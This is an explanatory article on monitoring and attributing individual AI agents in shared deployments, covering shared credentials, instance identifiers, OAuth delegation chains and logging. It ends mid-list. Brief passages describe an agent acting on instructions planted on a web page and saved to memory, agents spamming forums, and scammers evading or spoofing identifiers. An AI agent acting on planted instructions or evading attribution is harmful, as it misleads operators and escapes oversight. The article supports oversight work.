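# Monitoring and Attribution of Individual AI Agents in Shared Deployments

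## Shared AI deployments and the problem of telling agents apart

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. It usually consists of a language model, tools, and a program that calls the model in a loop. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and change records, and they often run many at once on the same accounts, servers and models. Monitoring individual agents means watching what each one does, and attribution means being able to establish afterwards which one did a given thing. Ordinary computer logs were not built for this, because they mostly identify accounts and machines, and several agents may share one account.

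Suppose a company runs ten agents that clean up customer data. All ten log in to the company's database through one service account, which is a login made for software rather than for a person. One night a table of orders disappears. The database log records the time, the deletion command, the name of the service account and a network address, which all ten agents share because they run on the same server. From this log, an investigator can conclude only that one of the ten deleted the table or that somebody else had the password. Disabling the account would stop at least nine agents that had nothing to do with the deletion, but leaving it open would let whoever deleted the table keep using the database.

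In the other common case, an agent uses an employee's login instead of a service account. For example, a sales manager builds an agent inside her company's customer-management software. The agent has the same access she does, and its actions are logged under her name. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes this pattern using data from Nudge Security, a firm that tracks AI tools in its customers' systems. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses the access grant or key of the employee who set it up, and the firm says the logs then show the employee rather than the agent. Employees also give logins directly to AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI* reports a survey by the credential-security company Dashlane in which 19% of 1,000 UK workers had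 shared a password, key or other login with an AI tool or agent.

With the shared service account, investigators know that software deleted the table but not which agent did it. With the manager's login, they must first find out whether it was a person or a program. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists both arrangements as mistakes to avoid and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high.

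### Agents, instances and sub-agents

A language model alone is not yet an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more of an agent the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less a human specifies how to pursue them. A model usually becomes more of an agent through the scaffolding around it, meaning the extra prompts, memory, tools and planning steps.

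An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and a particular person or program that started it. The ten agents in the database case may all be instances of one program that calls one model. They can still behave differently because each has its own instructions and perhaps its own tools, so knowing the program or the model is not enough to tell which agent was responsible.

An agent can also start further instances, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. Sub-agents increase the number of agents that could have taken a given action without adding any new account to the log. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking. Sub-agents have since become common, at least among the 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK surveyed for Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026),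 97% of whom said that they run agents that call other agents.

A shared deployment is one in which several agents or users share a model service, an account, a credential or a machine. Such deployments can involve hundreds of agents. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that the evaluation organisation METR investigated.

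### Monitoring, logging and attribution

Monitoring, logging and attribution are separate activities, and a company can do one without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is watching what agents do as they do it, usually with software, because agents act too fast and too often for a person to follow. Logging is keeping a record of what they did. Attribution is linking an act to an agent, an account, or the principal, which is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works.

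Monitoring does not require a log or attribution. Chan and colleagues compare it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without storing the conversation. A monitor in front of the database could have blocked every command that deletes a table, whichever of the ten agents sent it. But monitoring catches only what somebody can recognise as a problem at that moment, so it suits clear rules (no deletions, no payments above a set sum) and works poorly for harm that emerges over weeks.

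Logs cover that gap, since an investigator can use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the events took place. But a log is only as useful for attribution as the identifiers in it. The database in the opening case recorded the deletion correctly, but a longer log of the same kind would not have shown which agent was responsible. Someone has to record which agent issued a command when it is sent, or at least keep enough information elsewhere to work it out later. Investigators can often question an employee afterwards, but a commentary in SC Media points out that an agent may finish its task and shut itself down hours or days before anyone notices trouble, leaving only what the organisation preserved while the agent ran. The commentary's list of what to preserve includes who created the agent, what permissions it had and whether it started other agents.

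### Who can see what

The deleted table looks different to different parties. Suppose an outside company hosts the model that the ten agents call, another company hosts the database, and one of the lost orders belonged to a customer whose parcel never arrives.

The model provider, the company that hosts the model, receives every call. It can see the agent's text and the model's reply, including the request to run the deletion command. It does not see the command run, and learns the result only if the agent reports it in a later call. If all ten agents use the same key, their calls arrive mixed together as one customer's traffic. The provider also might not keep records of the calls. Chan and colleagues describe contracts under which providers do not log customers' inputs and outputs. Google's version at the time kept logs for 72 hours, so an investigation that began after that would have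 found no logs at the provider.

The deployer, which runs the agents or offers them to users, is in principle best placed to monitor them. It starts each instance, writes the instructions and chooses the tools, so it can name every agent and record what each one does. However, it may not know that an agent exists. The agents that Help Net Security describes run on external platforms such as project trackers, where the security software on company devices doesn't detect them. Many of the connections run directly between cloud services and bypass the company's network. Managers seem to underestimate this problem. In a Dashlane survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 92% of IT and security executives were confident they knew of every agent in their organisation, while a quarter of employees said they used AI tools their employer did not know about.

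The service provider operates the tool, website or interface on which the agent acts, which here is the database host. It can see exactly what happened on its own system, but not the prompt that led to it or what the agent did elsewhere. It often cannot tell whose agent it is dealing with. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a report by the security company Arkose Labs on agents that visit customer-facing websites. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, the website received no verified statement of the identity of the agent or of the person or company behind it. Arkose sorted the sessions itself and has a commercial interest in the problem, but even a much lower figure would mean that disclosure is not normal.

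The customer whose parcel never arrived sees only the outcome and may not know that an agent was involved. She can complain to the shop, but tracing the complaint to a particular agent depends on whether the shop, the database host and the model provider hold records that they can match. When agents share one account and one key, these companies have little to match on except the time.

### The three visibility measures of 2024

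Much of the current discussion goes back to Chan and colleagues, who asked what would give governments, companies and the public "visibility", by which they mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They proposed three kinds of measure. (Their "deployer" covers both the company that runs the agent and the company that serves the underlying model. The two are kept apart here because they see different things.)

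An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows that an agent was involved, or which one. On an image it could be a watermark, and on a request to a database or a bank it could be a line in the header, the block of technical information sent with the request. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can read it and, most important for the ten agents, how specific it is. A mark that means only "an AI agent sent this" would be enough in the case of the sales manager's login, but not in the case of the shared service account, where all ten agents would carry the same mark. That case needs a unique identifier for each instance, and Chan and colleagues think cryptographic methods may be necessary to assure others that such an identifier is genuine.

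They also suggest attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, with information about the underlying system, the instance (its goals, its permissions and whether a user or another agent started it) and the people and companies behind it. In their example, a regulator receives complaints from victims of a financial scam, finds the identifier in the transactions, matches it to the card and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. This gives people harmed by an agent a way to trace it, but only if it carried an identifier, which a scammer has good reason to avoid.

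The second measure, real-time monitoring, can use identifiers to look at several agents together. A thousand agents moving money quickly between accounts at the same moment may overload a system, even though any one of them may be harmless alone. A monitor that looks at each agent separately would not flag this. The third measure, activity logs, can range from brief summaries to a full record of everything an agent receives and does. Chan and colleagues propose more detailed logs for riskier activities, because fuller logs cost more and reveal more about the people the agents serve.

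The paper does not call for immediate adoption, and it concedes a large gap. All three measures rely on deployers, who already handle the agents' inputs and outputs and so can mark, watch and record them with little extra effort. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware has no such intermediary. The paper argued in 2024 that deployers were still the natural place to start, because the most capable models were available only through them. The gap hardly matters for the companies in the two opening cases, which are not trying to avoid tracking their own agents and have simply not given them separate identities.

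### How common shared credentials are

The figures that people cite most come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body that promotes security practice in cloud computing. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports an online survey from January 2026 with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire. One question asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

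| Identity under which the agent acts | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity (one issued to a piece of software) | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because respondents could give several answers. The 43% is therefore the share of organisations that reported shared accounts as one of their methods, not the share of agents that run on them.

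An earlier Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, published in February, collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity products, sponsored the survey. Strata reports that 35% of respondents rely on shared service accounts and 44% on static API keys (fixed secret strings that a program presents to gain access). The alliance's announcement says the 44% "use or plan to use" API keys, so the 35% may also include plans.

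Larger surveys by other vendors found similar results. Postman, which makes tools for building software interfaces, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about a third give every agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026). Oddly, the companies that design their interfaces most carefully share credentials more often (43.2%) than those that do not work this way at all (23.0%), apparently because they run many more agents. Gravitee, which sells agent management, found that only 17% of its respondents give each agent its own identity. Each of these companies profits from alarm about agents, and the gap between 17% and a third shows how much estimates can depend on the sample and the question. It seems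 safe to say that separate identities are a minority practice, but the exact share is unknown.

The most quoted figure is the 68% of January respondents behind the headline of Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In Baron's fuller wording, these respondents could not "very clearly" tell the actions of agents from those of humans, so the figure may include people who can do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly. That 25% is close to the 28% in the Strata survey who could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all their environments.

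Answering both questions would not be enough in the case of the ten agents. If one employee had started all ten, the company could distinguish software from staff perfectly and trace every job to the employee who ordered it, but still not know which agent deleted the table.

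## Choosing the unit: account, agent, session, sub-agent or single action

The company would have needed a log that recorded something narrower than the shared account to find out which of the ten agents deleted the orders table. A log or monitor's unit of observation is the entity it assigns events to. This unit can be as broad as a machine or as narrow as a single command, and the right choice depends on what someone will later want to know or do. Accounts are enough to split a bill between departments, but stopping one agent while the other nine keep running requires a way to identify that agent.

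### From the machine to the single action

The broadest unit in common use is the machine. An investigator can use a network address or server name to find where a command came from, which matters if an intruder is working from an unfamiliar computer. This did not help with the deleted table because all ten agents ran on one server.

An account identifier shows which login the sender of a command used, and so what permissions the command carried. But the log entry is the same for anyone who holds the password or key. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) describes accounts as too coarse because they only separate the activity of different users. API keys are also limited to one service. An agent that uses a hotel site and a bank has a different key at each, so the two companies cannot tell that they are dealing with the same agent.

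A user identifier names the person on whose behalf something happened. In the sales manager's case, every log entry has her identifier, which doesn't show whether she or her agent changed a record. The US standards agency NIST is starting its work on agents with roughly this problem. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST first wants baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated a task to them.

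The agent type is the program together with the model it calls. An investigator who knows the type can find every other copy of the same software, which a company needs to do when the software itself is at fault, for instance when a version misreads dates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, lists model identification among the techniques that can help researchers trace AI outputs. Model identification works at the level of the agent type or a coarser one, so it would not separate ten data-cleaning agents that all run the same program.

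An instance identifier does separate them, so the company could find the copy that sent the deletion command and look up the instructions and documents it had received. A session identifier groups a stretch of activity, so an investigator can see what happened before and after the deletion. But if several instances took part in the session, the investigator cannot tell from this identifier which one acted. A sub-agent identifier provides that information, but the investigator also needs the parent's identifier to find out where the task came from.

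An action identifier labels one command or tool call. It lets the company and the database host agree that they are looking at the same deletion. But to tell whether the agent followed a bad instruction, read a document an attacker had planted or misunderstood its task, they also need to see the steps that came before the deletion.

These units do not form a strict hierarchy. One running copy of an agent may serve several customers, and a sub-agent may log in through a different account from its parent. A log that records only the smallest unit can therefore be as hard to use as one that records only the largest, unless it also records how the units are linked.

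### How many candidates each identifier leaves

Suppose three users share one service account. Each runs four agents, and each agent has worked in five sessions during the past week. (An agent here is something a user sets up once and keeps using, such as an assistant that checks invoices every morning.) One of these sessions deleted a table. If the log records only the account, any of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sessions could be responsible.

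Information theory measures missing information in bits. One bit halves a set of equally likely candidates, so singling out one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, or about 5.9 bits for 60 sessions.

| Identifiers in the log | Candidate sessions | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account only | 60 | 5.9 |
| Account and user | 20 | 4.3 |
| Account, user and agent | 5 | 2.3 |
| Account, user, agent and session | 1 | 0 |

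The user identifier supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the agent identifier 2 bits and the session identifier 2.3 bits. They add up to the full 5.9 bits because each separates candidates that the previous ones left together. If all three users run the same four types of agent, a log with the agent type but no user leaves 15 sessions across the three users. An identifier adds less when another one already implies it. For example, if only one user has an invoice agent, the label "invoice agent" identifies that user, and a separate user identifier adds nothing for that agent's sessions.

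Real candidates are rarely equally likely. If the deletion has a timestamp and only six of the 60 sessions were active at that moment, 2.6 bits are missing instead of 5.9. If investigators suspect some sessions more than others, the missing information is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that session i was responsible. For example, if they give one session a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the other 59, the entropy is about 3.9 bits. They would still be wrong half the time if they blamed the session they suspect most.

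Even the last row of the table may not identify which agent acted. If the responsible session contained a parent agent and six sub-agents, any of the seven could have acted, and identifying the right one takes another 2.8 bits of information.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Singling out one of the three users takes 1.6 bits, and anyone who knows whose session it was can do so from the session identifier alone. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. An exact time or an unusual combination of tools can therefore help distinguish people as well as sessions, even in a log without names.

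### What counts as one instance

Chan and colleagues build their proposal on the instance, which they define as an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text the model processes to produce its next output, including the instructions and the conversation so far. For most purposes, an instance is roughly one session with a chatbot. The initial user can also be a group or another piece of software, so a sub-agent counts as an instance whose initial user is its parent agent.

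The suggested name has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Every instance of a system shares the first part, and the second part is unique to each instance. The ten agents might be `cleaner:01` to `cleaner:10`. A deployer could then attach something like the agent card to the name, with a list of the system's past incidents and the identifiers of any instances that started this one and any that it started.

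The definition is based on causal influence. Two instances influence each other only if they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account, so malicious instructions given to one are not by themselves a reason to suspect the other. Chan and colleagues use this idea to decide whether unclear cases involve one instance or two.

Suppose a user asks an agent to redo a reply, then continues the conversation from both versions. In the first, the agent transfers money, while in the second it only drafts a letter. The two branches share a beginning but don't affect each other afterwards, so each should have its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. With a single identifier, the transfer would appear in the history of the branch that drafted the letter.

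A reloaded chat is different because there is only one continuation. If a deployer saves a conversation and the user reopens it a week later, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should keep its identifier, since earlier incidents and text are still relevant to how the agent will behave. They also accept a new identifier linked to the old one.

Instances can also merge. For example, two users might let a program stage a debate between their instances and return one result to both. The combination draws on both conversations, but the original instances can continue separately, so it should have a new identifier linked to theirs. A deployer can assign this identifier only if it runs the program that combines the instances. If a user runs that program on their own computer and calls each instance separately, the deployer sees the two instances but has no sign that a third system exists.

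Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, can change how every instance behaves, so the fine-tuned system needs a new system identifier (the first half of the name) that links to the original. The same applies when a company swaps the model behind a product. Chan and colleagues treat ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 as different systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model, its scaffolding and a harness, the software that runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into actions. Giving an agent a new tool may change what it does as much as a new model would, so a system identifier that tracks only the model version can miss an important change. If a model swap happens during a conversation, the log should record when, because the context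 stays the same while the system changes.

Memory is the hardest case, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their main definition does not account for it. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a note to its memory file that all invoices should go to a certain address. On Friday, a new session loads the note and sends the invoices there. The two sessions have separate context windows, so they are two instances under the main definition. An investigator who examined only Friday's instance would find the note but not the page it came from.

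The paper's appendix gives a more general definition, which replaces the context window with an interaction history that begins when the system is loaded for a user. If saved memory counts as part of that history, Monday and Friday belong to one instance. Alternatively, the deployer can treat them as separate instances that share the memory file, as they share the bank account. This seems easier in practice, because the deployer records which session wrote each note and which sessions later read it, and does not have to decide how much memory makes two sessions the same instance.

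The exact boundary of an instance matters less than the links between an instance and its ancestors. Chan and colleagues point out that once an identifier leads to its ancestors, different definitions of an instance give an investigator the same relevant information. But users can avoid the links by copying an old conversation by hand into a new window, which creates a descendant that the deployer does not recognise as one. The deployer could look for similar text across a user's instances, though Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

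### Whether a client identifier names software or a running copy

People who work on OAuth have had a related disagreement. OAuth is a protocol that lets an application read someone's calendar, for example, without having her password. An application that uses OAuth has a client identifier, or `client_id`, which a service can log, but it is not always clear whether this identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it.

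This confusion long predates AI agents. Richer (2010) proposed two extra parameters that would distinguish copies of the same client, mainly to help users who had authorised more than one. Hunt and Nadalin (2013) wrote that all copies of an app that people installed on their own devices usually shared one client identifier, while applications on secure web servers typically had one for each instance. In the mailing-list thread *Client Instances of An Application*, Atkins preferred to give every instance its own identifier and secret.

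Whether a client identifier refers to one copy of a program or to many can also depend on how the client registers. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes dynamic registration as a process in which a running program sends its details to a server and receives a client identifier in return. Two copies that register separately can receive different identifiers. In the newer method, the identifier is the web address of a document that describes the client, and every copy can use the same address. The operator of a service that receives a client identifier may not know whether it belongs to one copy or is shared by several.

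McGuinness argues in *client instances are actors not new clients* that the identifier should name the software and a separate field should name the running copy. In his invented example, a company uses a vendor's planning agent, and one copy, working for an employee called Alice, sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The company's log contains the name of the agent software, Alice's name, the permission she had approved and a fingerprint of the cryptographic key. The vendor runs thousands of copies, and the company cannot tell from the log which one sent the records or whether another copy had started it. The company may have to choose between disabling the whole product and leaving the compromised copy running.

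McGuinness argues against solving this by giving each copy its own client identifier. If 1,000 agents each started five sub-agents a day, they would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year, in a system designed for a short list that administrators check by hand. Services would also be unable to recognize the application they had decided to trust, because its copies would appear as thousands of unrelated clients. He would rather add the identity of the copy, and of the copies that started it, to the token that an agent presents with its request. This requires a trustworthy party to vouch for that identity.

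McGuinness uses "instance" slightly differently from Chan and colleagues. He means a running process, such as a container or an installed app, within which user sessions take place, while they mean a context with an initial user. A process that holds separate conversations with twenty people is one instance by his definition and twenty by theirs. If one of those conversations goes wrong, an identifier for the process identifies the program and the machine but not the conversation. Anyone who promises "instance-level" logging should therefore explain which kind of instance they mean.

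The matter remains open at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. McGuinness set out his general proposal in a June 2026 draft that a later one has replaced. A companion draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), covers platforms where a single client identifier stands for many agents running at once. The minutes of a June meeting of the OAuth working group (IETF, 2026) record the idea of an "instance identifier separate from class identifier". Participants also asked whether they could leave agent identity to WIMSE, a neighbouring group that works on identities for running software. None of this is a standard, and Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion of a proposal does not mean the working group has accepted it.

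The two groups held a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers, and she admits that people in the field have not always distinguished precisely between software and an instance of it. She asks what a service needs to know when it deals with a sub-agent that another agent created. It may need to establish that the sub-agent has authority for a particular action, which does not necessarily require the name of the person who granted that authority. This is a useful objection to treating every missing piece of information as a missing identifier. The service may only have to decide whether to allow a request, whereas the vendor in McGuinness's example needs to find one copy among thousands.

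### Runs, calls and handoffs

Inside a deployer's own systems, choosing the unit mostly means choosing where to record. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted methods of logging agents into three levels, which a single method can combine. Execution-level logging covers a whole run and links its steps. Invocation-level logging captures individual calls to a model or tool. Communication-level logging captures exchanges between agents or between parts of a system, such as a message handing a task from one agent to another.

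A run corresponds roughly to a session, and an invocation to a single action. An interaction is harder to record because it belongs to two parties. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods capture local calls extensively but interactions between agents less consistently.

Suppose a sub-agent deleted the table after its parent asked it to "remove outdated orders". An invocation log would contain the deletion command, and an execution log would show it among the sub-agent's other steps. Without a record of the handoff, the investigator couldn't tell why the sub-agent deleted the table. Separate logs for each agent would not be enough, because the investigator must also be able to confirm that the message one agent sent is the message the other received.

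Some of the surveyed systems do preserve this connection. ReDel, which supports agents that start other agents, records the agents' messages and the relationships that form between them as they run. A method by Mishra and colleagues intercepts requests at a gateway between the agents and outside tools, and keeps the delegation identifiers attached to each request. Wang and colleagues note that a recorder outside the agent's software can cover activity the software does not log, but usually captures less about which agent was responsible, so someone has to work that out separately.

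### Whether every instance needs an identifier

The main reason to identify instances is that copies of the same agent can behave differently because of their instructions, an attacker or a malfunction. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that collects recommendations from many websites and starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum can cancel the agent's key, but the agent can still spam other sites. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, the deployer would receive several complaints about one instance and could shut down only that instance.

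Chan and colleagues also extend the earlier scam example to a user whose agent starts sub-agents with several different deployers to make the calls. Links from each sub-agent to the original agent would lead the police back to the user. They acknowledge that the police might be able to trace the network addresses with the help of internet providers, so the identifiers might only save time. The telephone company would also have to refuse calls from agents without identifiers.

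However, many instances do not last long enough to build up a useful history. Chan and colleagues compare their identifiers to an aircraft's tail number, which is used to look up maintenance and incident records that cover decades of flying. A sub-agent may exist for only 90 seconds, so its record would contain only the task it has just done, and its successor would start with a clean record. Chan and colleagues expect an instance's past incidents to be more useful for agents that persist over long periods. For short-lived ones, a service would learn more from the record of the agent type, the user or the deployer.

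The number of records also grows quickly. The three users in the earlier example had 12 agents and 60 sessions. If every session starts four sub-agents, there are 300 instances in a week, and at 50 actions per instance there are 15,000 actions to store and link. A monitor that compares each instance only with its own past also has very little data for learning what is normal.

People can also trust detailed identifiers too much. Chan and colleagues warn that if identifiers are easy to copy, an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and an innocent user might lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They think investigators should not rely on an identifier alone.

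These objections are convincing against using the instance as the only unit, but they do not show that companies should stop recording it. A lasting identifier for the agent can link the records of its history, while an instance identifier preserves the evidence about a particular event. As the owners of the orders table discovered, a company can group detailed records by agent or account later, but it cannot recover individual instances from a log that never separated them.

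That asymmetry matters most for actions that are hard to undo. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and single out settings such as financial transactions and contact with people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps with a limit on their requests. A company could apply the same thinking internally by recording the instance and its full chain of parents for every deletion or payment. For an agent that only summarises documents, identifying the agent and the session is probably enough.

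## Giving each agent its own credentials

To find out which agent sent a deletion command, a company needs the agent's name in the database's log, but another company may run the database. A name written into a request doesn't prove who sent it, because any program could write the same name. The usual solution is a credential, which is something a program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a secret key or a signed document. If each agent has a different credential and the database host records which one it received, an investigator can tell the agents' requests apart.

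### How an agent's name gets into a log

Suppose the company issues `cleaner:04`, one of the ten data-cleaning agents, its own credential. The agent presents the credential to the database, which checks it and records the agent's name in its log.

In the simplest arrangement, an administrator creates a key once and stores it where the agent can read it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes an automatic alternative that Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, is running in private pilots. When an agent starts, the platform checks properties that the agent cannot choose, such as what program it is, where it runs and under which service account. This check is called attestation. The platform then issues a credential that expires within minutes.

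Many short-lived credentials are tokens, which are signed pieces of text containing statements (known as claims) about who the holder is and when the token expires. In an AWS code example, a program requests a signed token, specifies which application the token is for and sets its lifetime to 300 seconds.

The agent next presents its credential to the database. Oswal and Cadeddu use mutual TLS for this. TLS is the encryption that protects websites, and in the mutual version both sides prove their identity. They warn against reading the agent's name from a request header instead, because the agent could then choose its own identity.

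The database checks that a trusted issuer signed the credential, that it has not expired, and that the issuer intended it for this database. The host's access rules then determine whether `cleaner:04` may delete tables.

The last step, in which the database logs the agent's name, is easy to overlook because the request succeeds without it. Logging can vary even within one cloud. AWS states that only some of its services log the user a program is acting for. Its guidance on agents also warns that the tags companies attach to an agent's account appear mainly in log entries for administrative operations, so it recommends searching by the account's name instead. A company that gives every agent its own credential should therefore check that the agents' names appear in the logs it would need.

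### What each kind of credential can identify

Credentials differ in how precisely they identify the agent behind a request, and this also determines how much work stops when someone disables one.

| Arrangement | Finest unit it usually identifies | What stops if the company disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key or service account | The account | Every agent that uses it |
| Dedicated service account | One agent or agent type | All running copies of that agent |
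| Workload identity | One program, or one copy if the copies have separate names | Every copy with that name |
| Agent directory | The agent as the company registered it | Everything that runs under that entry |
| Token with agent and session claims | One session, sometimes with the agents that led to it | That session, if the service checks for it |

For a dedicated account, AWS recommends one role (a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily) for each agent type, with a name such as `agent-role-` followed by the agent's name. This separates a data cleaner from an invoice agent, but ten copies of the data cleaner would share a role. As a partial remedy for agents that start others, AWS suggests that a parent agent put its own identifier in the session name when it takes on a sub-agent's role. The session name then appears in the log, but the program that takes on the role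 supplies it, so the entry is only as reliable as that program.

An agent with its own role can also go unidentified in the log if it can switch to a role meant for people. AWS therefore advises companies to set a rule across all their accounts that blocks agents from switching to those roles.

Workload identity comes from cloud computing, where a workload is a running program such as a container. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives workloads names such as `spiffe://example.com/data-cleaner`. The issuing system checks the workload and gives it a short-lived certificate or token. The IETF's WIMSE group is working on ways to use such identities across systems.

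Companies often run several identical copies of a workload, called replicas, under one name because any of them can do the job. If the ten data cleaners were replicas under one service account, attestation would find the same properties in each, and the log would list all ten under the same name. The company could give each replica its own name, but this would fail if all ten agents ran in a single process, because the platform would treat them as one workload.

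Commercial agent directories assign identities to agents rather than machines. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for example, lists agents in the same kind of directory that companies use for staff accounts, so administrators can set an agent's permissions or disable it. Such a directory can distinguish between registered agents, but it can't distinguish between sessions of the same agent unless the platform adds a session identifier or registers each session.

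AWS has a comparable directory in its AgentCore service. When an agent works for someone, AgentCore checks that person's token and issues another that identifies both the agent and the person. In December 2026, AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). That would identify agents more finely than most of the arrangements in the table. However, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes these identities as a preview, and it is not yet clear how they work for sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds.

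### Delegation and impersonation

None of these names records how an agent got its task. To record that, the sub-agent's request also has to carry the names of the agents above it and of the person who started the work. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the main existing standard for this. A program sends a token to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a different token for its next request.

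Suppose Alice, who manages the company's order data, asks `planner:01` to tidy up the database. The planner gives the job to `cleaner:04`, which starts `archiver:07` to remove old tables. The three agents obtain their tokens as follows:

1. The planner sends the server Alice's token as the `subject_token`, for the person it works for, and its own credential as the `actor_token`, for the party that will act. It receives a token with Alice as the subject and `planner:01` as the actor.
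2. The planner passes this token to `cleaner:04`, which sends it to the server as the new `subject_token` along with its own credential. The server makes `cleaner:04` the current actor and moves the planner one level down.
3. The archiver repeats the process and asks for a token that it can use only at the orders database.

The final token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
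  "aud": "https://orders-db.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "delete-tables",
  "exp": 1796094300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "archiver:07",
    "act": {
      "sub": "cleaner:04",
      "act": {
        "sub": "planner:01"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The `sub` claim identifies the person whose authority the agents are using, `scope` gives the permission, and `exp` gives the expiry time, here 03:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The outermost `act` claim identifies the agent acting now, and each nested `act` claim identifies an earlier agent. If the database host logs the whole structure, an investigator can see that `archiver:07` sent the deletion command and trace the task back to Alice.

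Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while using some of Alice's rights. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the three exchanges could end in a token with `"sub": "alice"` and no `act` claim. The database would then treat the archiver as Alice, and its log would show that she deleted the table. The token could still limit what the archiver may do and for how long, so impersonation is safer than giving the agent her password. But it leaves the database host with the same attribution problem as the sales manager's agent did. The company might be able to recover the agents' names from the authorization server, if that server recorded the exchanges.

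Support for RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that agents will appear in a log, because the `actor_token` is optional and the authorization server's operator decides whether to issue tokens that name both the agent and the party it acts for.

The standard also requires a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. The database can refuse the deletion because `archiver:07` sent it, but not because `planner:01` appears further down the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are informational only. A service can log them, and an investigator can use them as leads.

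This restriction exists because the authorization server signs the token, but the agents in the chain do not each sign their own step. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, explains that the service must therefore trust the latest issuer to have preserved the chain. If a faulty server dropped `cleaner:04`, the database would receive a shorter chain with a valid signature. The extension would add separately signed evidence for the earlier steps.

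The chain also cannot distinguish between agents that share a name. If every data cleaner were called `cleaner`, a chain containing that name twice could mean that one agent made two exchanges or that it started a copy of itself. The standard has no explicit rule on whether a server should keep or merge repeated entries.

Systems can also put the same information in different places. In a method that AWS describes for its Cognito login service, the token identifies the agent in the `sub` claim and the user in a claim called `onBehalfOf`. This is almost the reverse of the example above, where `sub` contains Alice. A company that combines logs from both systems has to translate between the two formats, or it may list agents as users.

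### Marking a coding agent's actions in CloudTrail

Coding agents on engineers' laptops often use the engineer's own access to company systems. In a December blog post, *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) shows how to record the agent as well as the engineer in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services. AWS had recently expanded its trusted identity propagation feature, which can now copy claims from an outside login system into CloudTrail.

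Steele starts from information that coding agents already provide. When they start another program, they set environment variables, named values that the new program can read. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID` and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. The method then works in five steps:

1. An engineer or an agent runs an AWS command on the laptop, and the AWS software calls a helper program to obtain credentials.
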